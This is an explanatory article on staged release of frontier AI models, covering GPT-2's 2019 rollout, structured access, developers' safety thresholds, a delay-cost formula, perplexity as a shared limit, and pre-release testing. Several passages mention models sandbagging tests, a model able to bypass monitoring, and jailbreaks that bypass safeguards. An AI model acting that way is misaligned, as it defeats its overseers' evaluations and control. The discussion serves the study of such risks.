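# Staged release of powerful AI models: thresholds, testing, access and incentives

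## What staged release is and what the stages are for

Staged release means making an artificial intelligence (AI) model available in steps, with a decision between one step and the next. A developer might release a weaker version first, or give a small group of users access before the public, and go further only if tests and early use reveal no reason not to. Each decision point is a gate, which a model may pass only if it meets stated conditions. The term became familiar through GPT-2, a language model that the laboratory OpenAI released in stages over nine months in 2019.

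### GPT-2, February to November 2019

GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text and, by doing this repeatedly, can continue a headline into a whole article. OpenAI trained it in four sizes, measured in parameters, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The company published the version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Larger versions wrote coherent text more reliably, so size served as a rough proxy for danger.

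OpenAI worried that its model would make deception easier. Its announcement of 14 February, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), lists misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). OpenAI withheld the large model without promising a full release, called the decision an experiment and said it would discuss it again in six months. This became the standard example of staged release, but the company introduced that plan only in a May update, which MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) described as a revised stance.

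Between releases, OpenAI watched online forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns, worked on detecting machine-written text, and shared its larger models with research partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's articles. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute examined how extremists could use the model, the University of Oregon looked for biases in its output, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection. The standard sharing agreement barred commercial use and required a progress update every four weeks. Partners had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submission, and the company could block publication, but only on safety grounds.

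Not all the results favoured release. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. By November the Cornell researchers had scored the credibility of three sizes of the model out of 10, giving 6.07 to the 355-million version, 6.72 to the 774-million and 6.91 to the largest. OpenAI took the small difference between the top two scores as a reason to publish. The Middlebury group, however, showed that extremists could adapt the model. It fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on a small special collection of texts) on four ideologies and generated synthetic propaganda for each.

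Detection also fell short of the standard OpenAI had set. In August the company had estimated that a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy, but its detector recognised about 95% of the largest model's text. Monitoring of online forums found discussion of misuse, but no large-scale misuse and no clear sharing of malicious code. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that this method cannot rule out misuse by states or skilled criminals.

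As a gate, the November decision was loose. OpenAI had said in August that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan, but it never said what finding would be bad enough. The absence of visible misuse doesn't show that staging prevented any, because nobody knows what an immediate release would have led to. By August, OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other developers released larger language models before November. OpenAI said it kept to its schedule anyway to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

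Critics had raised the replication problem within a day of the announcement. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, estimated that rebuilding the model would cost about $100,000 and take at least a couple of months. He welcomed the extra time, but noted that a foreign power planning to disrupt an election could afford to rebuild the model, while many of the people who would have to defend against it could not, and would understand the threat less well without the model. Howard did not claim to know which consideration mattered more. But Vanya Cohen, who had helped to build a public replica, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

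The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that OpenAI had published a list of risks without a rigorous assessment and had let journalists try the full model before academics could study it. The EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure", in which security researchers keep a software flaw quiet until the vendor has fixed it. No vendor can patch believable fake text, and in February OpenAI had set no date for release. The May plan partly addressed the complaint about dates. The lack of a vendor remains a difference, because some risks have to be addressed across society, and no single party can report that this work is finished.

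### When the model stays on the developer's servers

At each public stage of the GPT-2 release, OpenAI put a model's weights on the internet. Weights are a model's trained parameters, and a model has open weights when anyone may download them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without supervision, fine-tune it and pass it on, and the developer can never recall them.

For this reason Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, classes GPT-2 as "selective disclosure", a weaker kind of control. Withholding the larger sizes was imprecise, because a smaller model is worse at everything, including the good uses. He illustrates the difficulty with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose developers at Microsoft worried about offensive output and so published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not generate text with what was published, but those who found substitute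 code online had full use of the model. Shevlane argues that with know-how of this sort, no amount of disclosure enables only the beneficial uses.

His alternative is structured access, in which people use the model as a tool without receiving the information they would need to rebuild or alter it. OpenAI did this with GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. It kept the model on its own machines and let approved customers reach it through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. Shevlane distinguishes two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. For example, a developer that does not want its model to give medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want it for diagnosis. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from removing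 the use controls or training a copy on the model's answers.

Most safeguards depend on the developer hosting the model and keeping its weights private. Safeguards lower the risk from a model's abilities without removing those abilities. They include refusals trained into the model, classifiers (separate models that screen requests or answers and block some of them), monitoring of use, and identity checks. A user who has the weights can train the refusals away and run the model without the other safeguards. On a hosted model, the developer can tighten any safeguard overnight or withdraw a function that proves harmful.

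The drawback of staged release is that the developer decides who gets what access. Shevlane answers that open weights do not spread power in the most important sense, because each user gains the freedom to use the technology as they like but no say over how others use it. Governments or independent bodies could set the access rules instead, but that is a fair answer only where such a body exists. Elsewhere, the choice stays with a company that also earns money from the model.

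Hosting also made the term "staged release" less precise. In the post *Staged release*, Zach Stein-Perlman finds no precise definition for models available only through an API, and lists three things the term may cover: releasing a weaker version before the full model, admitting a small number of users first, or initially withholding some functions or applications, such as fine-tuning. He also distinguishes deployment, which includes use solely inside the company, from release, which requires users outside it. The distinction matters because a developer can use a model heavily inside the company for months before releasing it, and some of the risks begin during that period.

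*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) orders release options from fully closed to fully open. Who holds the model's weights determines the last column of the table.

| Level of access | What outsiders get | Example | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher | Nothing to withdraw |
| Gradual or staged | More at each step | GPT-2 | Depends on the step reached |
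| Hosted | Use through a web page or app | Midjourney | Yes |
| Cloud or API | Requests from their own software, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 | Yes |
| Downloadable | The weights | Meta's OPT-175B | No |
| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM | No |

Staged release differs from the other levels in this list because it describes movement between them. OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, for example, began as a hosted service and moved to an API seven months later. Solaiman also describes staging as running over a predetermined time, but a timetable alone doesn't make the next step depend on test results. A plan to move slowly along the gradient also works only while the weights are secure. Stability AI first offered its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and meant to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

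### What the interval is for

The interval is the time between the first restricted access and wide availability. *Release Strategies* and later writing justify it as time to find faults, improve safeguards, and let people outside the developer prepare.

The most familiar purpose of a stage is to find faults. A company's own testers cannot foresee every use, and early users bring their own tasks. Testing a weaker version can also help predict the faults of a stronger one. When OpenAI probed GPT-2 for bias, reading at least 100 outputs for each prompt, it found that the model tended to make "the criminal" a man. It also found that the 774-million-parameter version, the second largest, did not differ significantly from the largest in its biases on gender, race or religion.

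*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends independent audits during a staged release, and a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Auditors chosen by the developer may fear losing access if they publish unflattering findings. The GPT-2 partners depended on OpenAI in this way, and OpenAI also reviewed their manuscripts, though the agreement limited its grounds for refusal.

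Finding a fault early is most useful if the developer can still fix it, which is easier with hosted models. Between stages, while few people are exposed, the developer can retrain refusals, adjust a classifier that blocks too much or too little, and close accounts that break the rules. OpenAI could not make such changes to copies of GPT-2 that people had already downloaded. Its main technical countermeasure was the detector, and publishing it for researchers also helped anyone who wanted to evade it.

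The time between stages also lets people outside the company prepare. If a model is good at finding flaws in software, the people who maintain that software need time to repair it before attackers have the same help. Professions and public bodies need time to decide who may use a capability, for what, and within which limits. In 2019 this preparation produced a template for sharing models between organisations and a project on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and researchers. OpenAI also hoped the public would become more sceptical of what it reads, but offered no measure of whether it did.

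These purposes take different amounts of time. A developer may correct a faulty classifier in days, whereas Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. A company that has finished its own repairs can therefore declare a stage complete when outsiders have barely begun their research. An observer can check for this by asking what each purpose required and which result would have delayed the next stage.

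### When staging is worth the delay

Some doubt that staged release is needed. Stein-Perlman argues that few releases advance the frontier by much, and that small jumps hardly need smoothing. Staging also seems unnecessary to him if a company assesses risk well enough to find whatever dangerous abilities a model has, keeps a safety margin in case the assessment falls short, makes the model resistant to users who try to trick it, and monitors for misuse.

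He says staging matters more under two conditions. The first is that models are capable enough for even a smallish advance to enable catastrophic misuse, which he thought was not yet true when he wrote. The second is that a company does poorly on the rest of the list, and his impression was that no company yet did all of it very well. He tentatively asked companies to release frontier models at first without fine-tuning or powerful scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps), or to give fuller access only to trusted users or to so few others that the company can and does watch them closely.

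There is evidence in 2026 that both conditions hold, at least in computer security. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability under its own safety framework, and Axios reported that month that the company would reserve the model's full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. If OpenAI's assessment of its own model is right, the argument from small jumps no longer applies in this field, because even a modest improvement on a dangerous model may be dangerous. The restriction also suggests that OpenAI did not expect its other safeguards to be enough on their own. Stein-Perlman's objection still holds for a model that does little more than those already on the market.

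When staging is worth the delay, most of the work comes before anyone outside the company uses the model. The developer sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers further safeguards or a halt, and usually describes it in a published policy called a frontier safety framework. It then tests the model against that threshold. Testing requires elicitation, which means trying to bring out everything the model can do, because a careless test will make a dangerous model look safe. Meanwhile, the developer controls how its own staff and systems use the model. Next it chooses the first outside users, often through trusted access, which gives wider permissions to people whose identity and purpose it has checked. It uses this period of limited access for repairs and preparation, as Anthropic set out to do with Project Glasswing, and then widens access, keeps it the same or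 withdraws it. Publishing the weights comes last, if at all, because it cannot be undone. Governments, the metrics a company uses to reward its staff, and competitors with similar models can influence any of these decisions.

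## Setting the threshold and the rule for deciding

A developer that plans to release a model in stages has to decide in advance what would stop the release. A complete rule specifies the harm the developer fears, the ability that would make that harm possible, the evidence that counts, and the safeguards a model with that ability needs. It also specifies who decides and who can overrule the decision. If the developer leaves any of this out, someone will fill it in later, when they already know the model's results and may have a launch date to meet.

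Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe two linked conditions at the core of a gate. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator is a measurable sign that safeguards work, such as the share of harmful requests that a classifier blocks. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach its own threshold too, and a developer that cannot meet it pauses development or deployment. The right thresholds depend on a risk tolerance, meaning the probability and severity of harm that the developer will accept. Without one, a developer has no basis for requiring the classifier to block 99% of harmful requests rather than 90%. Stelling and colleagues also want thresholds to include a safety margin, because dangerous abilities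 can arise unexpectedly.

### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

For example, version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI deliberately set the bar this high and deals with smaller harms by other means.

OpenAI tracks an ability under the framework only if the risk meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the ability to the harm, the harm must be severe, and evaluations must be able to measure the ability. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, or at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021. Finally, the harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI judged that three fields meet all five criteria: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

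The criteria leave out slow and diffuse harms. Much of what OpenAI feared from GPT-2 would now fall outside the framework because the company handles persuasion separately. It does so through limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

Each field has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented route to such harm.

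| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full engineering cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting relevant flaws | Builds working attacks on unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
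| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

Some of these definitions are easier to apply than others. An outsider with access to the company's records could check whether progress took a fifth of the time, but experts could disagree about what counts as "meaningful" help or a "reasonably hardened" target. One strength of the biology threshold is its fixed baseline, since OpenAI compares the model's help with the tools available in 2021. If the baseline moved with the market, each new model would add only a little to the last one, and the combined increase could exceed the threshold without any single model crossing it.

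The threshold also determines which safeguards a model needs. A model at High needs security controls during development, and in biology and cybersecurity it also needs protection against misuse before outsiders can use it. For cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires protection against misbehaviour by the model itself before large-scale use inside the company, because a model that can bypass monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

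At the Critical level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. In April 2025 it had not yet written the Critical standard, and its instruction for all three fields was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet such a standard. A halt is a strict default, but it leaves OpenAI to write the standard when a model is close to needing it, which is when the company has the strongest reason to choose requirements it can already meet.

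OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews a capabilities report on whether the model has crossed a threshold and a safeguards report on how well the protections work. The group then assesses the remaining risk and can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI thus specifies who decides, which many developers fail to do, but those leaders are also responsible for the company's revenue. The board committee is therefore an effective check only if it learns of a disagreement before the release.

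In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, as its models approached or crossed the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. *Path to Astra*, which rated Astra Critical on 1 September, still referred readers to the April 2025 version. *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, arranged OpenAI's protections by stage, from research through internal deployment to external deployment. That puts more weight on the period before release, but a list of protections for each stage can't replace a definition of the ability that triggers them.

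Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 around risk reports, in which it assesses the danger from its models together with the safeguards on them. For chemical and biological weapons it has two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones, much as OpenAI separates High from Critical. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and early-warning tests that should alert the company before a model reaches one. Outsiders can check a fixed list of safeguards for each level more easily than they can check a risk report. A risk report can account for how several abilities and safeguards combine, but readers have to judge an argument written by a company that wants to release the model.

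### When the tests do not settle the question

A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but showing that a model lacks one is much harder because testers may have failed to bring out an ability the model has. Developers therefore need a rule for inconclusive results. The precautionary rule is to treat a model as above the threshold when developers cannot show that it is below.

OpenAI applied this rule to ChatGPT agent, a system released in July 2025 that could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own virtual computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the system as High in biology and chemistry. In February 2026 it took the same precaution in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI still released both, though the rule changed the conditions of release.

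The precaution is more disruptive at the Critical threshold, where it can stop work inside the company. When OpenAI's own tests suggested in August 2026 that Astra might be Critical, the company paused internal work on the model until it could meet stricter security controls, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported.

The main argument for the precautionary rule is its effect on testing. If a developer may treat a model as safe until somebody proves otherwise, weak tests make release easier. Under the precautionary rule, a developer whose tests are too weak to settle the question has to apply the safeguards. OpenAI applies similar reasoning to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The company's testers must either overcome the sandbagging or assume a cautious upper bound on what the model could do.

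The argument against the rule is that safeguards also block legitimate work, so a biologist may meet refusals because of a danger that nobody has demonstrated. The threshold can also stop separating dangerous models from the rest, because as models improve, "we cannot rule it out" becomes true of every new one. A developer can limit both problems by publishing which tests were inconclusive and what result would let it lower the rating. Otherwise, an observer can't tell if the developer is being cautious or avoiding saying whether the model crossed the threshold.

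### Weighing the cost of a delay

Once the developer has classified a model, it still has to decide whether to hold it back and for how long. A simple comparison of expected costs helps to organise the decision. Hold when

p × r × L > D

Here p is the probability that the model is dangerous, L is the loss if a dangerous model is released now, r is the share of that loss that delaying release would prevent, and D is the loss the delay causes.

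As an invented example, if p is 5% and L is $10 billion, the expected loss from releasing now is $500 million. If the delay costs $100 million, holding is worth the cost only if it would prevent more than 20% of the loss (r > 0.2). At r = 0.3, holding saves $150 million on average, but at r = 0.1 it saves only $50 million.

People can therefore agree on how dangerous a model is and still disagree about holding it, because they expect different things from the delay. The value of r is high if the developer uses the time to repair the model and defenders use it to prepare. It is close to zero if nobody uses the time, or if a rival is about to release an equivalent model. Anyone who proposes a hold should say what work will happen during it.

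The developer can use the same comparison to decide when to stop waiting. Suppose the first month of delay brings r to 0.3, and a second month would raise it to 0.35 for another $100 million. The second month would save only $25 million more, so the developer should release the model after the first. Limited access can also change the result. Suppose the developer in the case where r was 0.1 gives a small group of vetted users access during the delay. If that cuts the cost of waiting to $40 million and lowers r only to 0.09, holding the model back from everyone else saves $45 million and becomes worthwhile.

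The threshold for p depends heavily on L. For harm on the scale that OpenAI defines as severe, L might be $200 billion. With r at 0.1 and D at $100 million, holding is worthwhile whenever p exceeds 0.5%. Hardly any test can show that the probability of danger is below that level, which is the best reason for the precautionary rule in fields where losses could be so large.

The rule leaves out several things. The company bears a large part of D as lost revenue, while most of L falls on other people, so a company that counts only its own costs will release too early. D should also include what the public loses by waiting, such as medical research the model would have sped up or software flaws it would have helped fix. Because the rule uses an average, it treats a 5% chance of losing $10 billion as equal to a certain loss of $500 million, though many people would pay extra to avoid a catastrophe,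 and some would refuse to put a price on deaths at all. Nobody knows p or r with any precision, either. The calculation is most useful for finding out which estimate the decision depends on, but people can adjust the estimates to get the answer they prefer. A developer can guard against this by having people with no stake in the launch write down p and r before the final test results arrive.

### What the published frameworks leave open

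Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI examined how well developers' frameworks do all this. They scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs its decisions. For each framework, they recorded a score on every criterion, along with their reasons, supporting quotations from the framework and a suggestion for improvement.

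The scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%. The gap between the median and the combined best practice was widest in governance, at 20% versus 75%. Companies can borrow governance from older industries, so technical difficulty is a poor excuse for that gap. In risk analysis, even the combined best practice reached only 39%, which may mean that the methods do not exist yet.

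The scores rate published documents, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They measure whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. Scoring also involves judgement, and one of the scorers, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the risk management framework behind the criteria. Anthropic was scored before it rewrote its document in February 2026. The study is still good evidence about what an outsider can hold a company to, because an outsider can rely only on the published text.

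The most common gaps match three signs that a gate will fail. One is a vague threshold. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Most also used "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major steps such as pausing development. A reader can check a threshold by asking whether two people with the same test results would have to reach the same verdict.

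California's SB-53 may even encourage developers to write vague frameworks. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, so a developer can reduce its risk of a fine by promising less. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

Another sign is that a developer changes a threshold as its models approach it. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had become weaker between versions without a clear justification. A revision can be legitimate, since a threshold written in 2023 may rest on a mistaken idea of how an attack would work. An observer can check whether the new version would allow the release of a model that the old one would have held back. A developer that revises in good faith can address this concern in advance by publishing a log of changes with reasons and rating its newest model under both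 versions.

The last sign is that the framework doesn't make clear who has the final decision or a veto, which was true of most frameworks. If no named person has to approve a release, it can go ahead by default. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors.

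### Perplexity as a shared threshold

Each threshold so far belongs to a single company, which can change it alone. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that the whole industry could use. On 22 November its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. OpenAI adopted the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay signed by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman.

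A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. To score the model, its developer takes a text that was not in the training data, notes the probability pᵢ that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and averages the logarithms over all N tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

A lower score means better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would score 0. If it gave each one a probability of one half, it would score 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to this score. In the second case it is 2, which is the same uncertainty as a choice between two equally likely tokens each time.

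OpenAI computes the score on code from its own internal codebase. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

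His argument for the measure rests on this uncertainty. He believes that surprising abilities mainly appear as models get better at prediction, and that from 2027 AI could make prediction improve faster than monitoring does. Developers would therefore agree on a score that none of them may pass until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out while working out an answer. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that OpenAI, in its essay, also wanted the first threshold to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model.

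Pachocki listed four weaknesses himself, which Mint's *Explained* reproduces:

- Developers use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress made after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.
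- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of any text is unpredictable. Near that floor, small improvements in the score would go with larger gains in intelligence.

Scores are hard to compare partly because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. If the first scores 0.80 per token, the second scores 1.00, because the same total uncertainty is spread over fewer tokens. Microsoft avoided this problem by using OpenAI's test set, with permission, and the same method of dividing text. Its model MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The blogger thezvi recounts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, suggested other laboratories may need to report a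 score per byte of text instead.

Perplexity's failure to capture gains from later training is a more serious problem. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in perplexity in OpenAI's figures, although they are almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from reasoning and post-training. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have let most of those advances through. OpenAI allows for this by proposing to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, but those evaluations then have to catch whatever perplexity misses, and they bring back the disputes over vague thresholds.

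Pachocki also set no first limit or date for the gate, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, citing TechCrunch, reported in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) that Altman and Brockman had not explained how anyone would enforce the limits, and that outsiders cannot verify scores computed on OpenAI's private code. A perplexity score also does not identify a specific harm, so a developer cannot use it to decide which safeguards to build. It could still serve as an early trigger, because a developer can compute it before knowing what a new model can do. A sharp fall would be a reason to pause training and test for dangerous abilities.

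## Testing the model before the decision

A pre-release evaluation has to establish what the model can do without safeguards, and then how much of the danger remains with them on. The order matters because evaluators can't distinguish a model that refuses to plan an attack from one that is unable to until someone gets past the refusal.

### From automated tests to a written judgement

Automated tests come first because it is practical to repeat them on every checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. In capture-the-flag challenges, for example, a model has to break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). When AISI tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced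 in April 2026, the model succeeded on them 73% of the time.

Specialists then work with the model directly. A biologist can follow up on a partly correct answer or notice a danger that nobody wrote a test for. Experts also build longer exercises, because capture-the-flag challenges test one skill at a time and a real cyberattack links dozens of steps.

The next step is full elicitation, in which testers use a version of the model with weaker refusals, give it tools, and let it work for as long as it keeps making progress. Letting it work longer can change the result. AISI normally limits a model to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep its scores comparable over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest hacking tasks every time under that limit, and solved the sixth every time as well without it. In a longer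 exercise, AISI allowed 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it had used them all. A score from a run that ends this way is a lower bound on what a well-funded attacker could get from the model.

Testers then switch the safeguards back on and attack the product that users will receive. They look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to help with something it should refuse. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers written by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Before releasing a model that could help non-experts make biological weapons, a developer following the template would verify that testers cannot find a universal jailbreak, a single method that bypasses the safeguards generally, in thousands of hours of attacks.

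Finally, the developer writes down its judgement and the reasons for it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company's published account of its tests, treats the model as CB-1 (known chemical or biological weapons) but not CB-2 (novel ones). Anthropic reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Because Anthropic gave these reasons, readers can tell that the judgement might not hold for a later model without those weaknesses.

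The judgement also needs a safety margin, because tests never bring out everything a model can do and abilities grow between tests. METR's template suggests a cyber threshold at which a model solves, half the time, challenges that take a median expert eight hours. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks leading models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months. At that pace, it grows 2.4-fold in six months. A developer that runs full tests twice a year should therefore act when its models can complete tasks of about 3.3 hours, since they could pass the eight-hour threshold before the next test. Safeguards can have a margin too. Anthropic temporarily made Opus 5.5's jailbreak protections stricter than usual while it worked to reduce the number of harmless requests its classifiers blocked.

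### How long outside testers have had

Outside testers need time for this work, and most have had little. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the published figures, with quotations from system cards and testers' reports. An AI model did the research and miclchen spot-checked it, so these figures are less certain than the one for Opus 5.5, which comes directly from METR (2026). SecureBio is a biosecurity nonprofit. The last column converts each period into weekdays for comparison with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

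| Model and release date | Outside tester | Time for testing | Weekdays, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint | 5 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | Three working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, on two checkpoints | 6 |
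| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | METR | 10 business days | 10 |
| EU code, for most systemic risks | | At least 20 business days | 20 |

All six testing periods are shorter than 20 days. The one for GPT-5 comes closest. METR received its first GPT-5 checkpoint four weeks before the release, but it is unclear whether METR's access lasted until the release. The table may not represent the industry, because many developers don't publish testing times.

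A short testing window can prevent an assessment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received a first checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, ahead of a launch on 5 February. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. Declining was more honest than issuing a hurried pass, but a reader who sees Apollo's name among the testers could still assume that it approved the model.

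Short testing windows are easiest to justify for a small upgrade. A tester who examined the previous model can rerun the same tests in days, and every week of delay has a downside. More testers can also make up for some of the lost time. Microsoft had over 70 experts test GPT-5 for several weeks, although as OpenAI's largest investor it was not an independent tester. These arguments are weak for a new kind of system, and even for an upgrade, three days leave almost no time to investigate a surprising result.

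The scope of a test matters as much as its length. METR used five tasks to examine whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic. It did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds or to assess the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends). METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic's statement that external testing was consistent with its own finding on AI research supports only that finding, not the rest of the system card.

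Results can also arrive too late to affect the release decision. METR's tests of OpenAI's o1-preview ended on 9 September 2024, three days before the launch. For GPT-5, METR gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August 2025, six days before the release. A company that has already set a launch date has a strong reason to explain away a bad result, though these dates do not show that OpenAI would have ignored one. A developer can avoid this problem by setting the launch date only after it receives the testers' report. If the company publishes the dates of the report and the launch, an observer can then compare them.

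### What ten attempts can show

AISI's longer hacking exercise, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts.

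The success rate appears to have doubled, but ten attempts per checkpoint leave wide margins of error. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 65% for the first checkpoint and from 26% to 88% for the second. If both had a true success rate of 45%, chance would produce a gap of at least three successes in about 26% of comparisons. The later checkpoint also completed AISI's second exercise, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence of improvement because the earlier one had never completed it.

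Small samples are better at showing that an ability exists. One complete attack proves that the model can carry one out, and an attacker may need only one. Even if the true success rate were 7%, 30 independent attempts would give an attacker an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. But AISI's simulation had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The result applies to small, weakly defended networks, and AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

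The two results also show why testers need the checkpoint that the developer will release. Both versions were called Mythos Preview, and AISI noted that its estimates can change meaningfully with later versions of the same model. If a company tests one checkpoint and releases a more capable one, the published results don't describe the model people are using. Further training can also change what a model refuses. Waiting for the final checkpoint leaves less time for testing, so a sensible compromise is to start early and rerun the decisive tests on the final version. Observers should check whether the developer says the tested and released checkpoints are identical or lists what changed.

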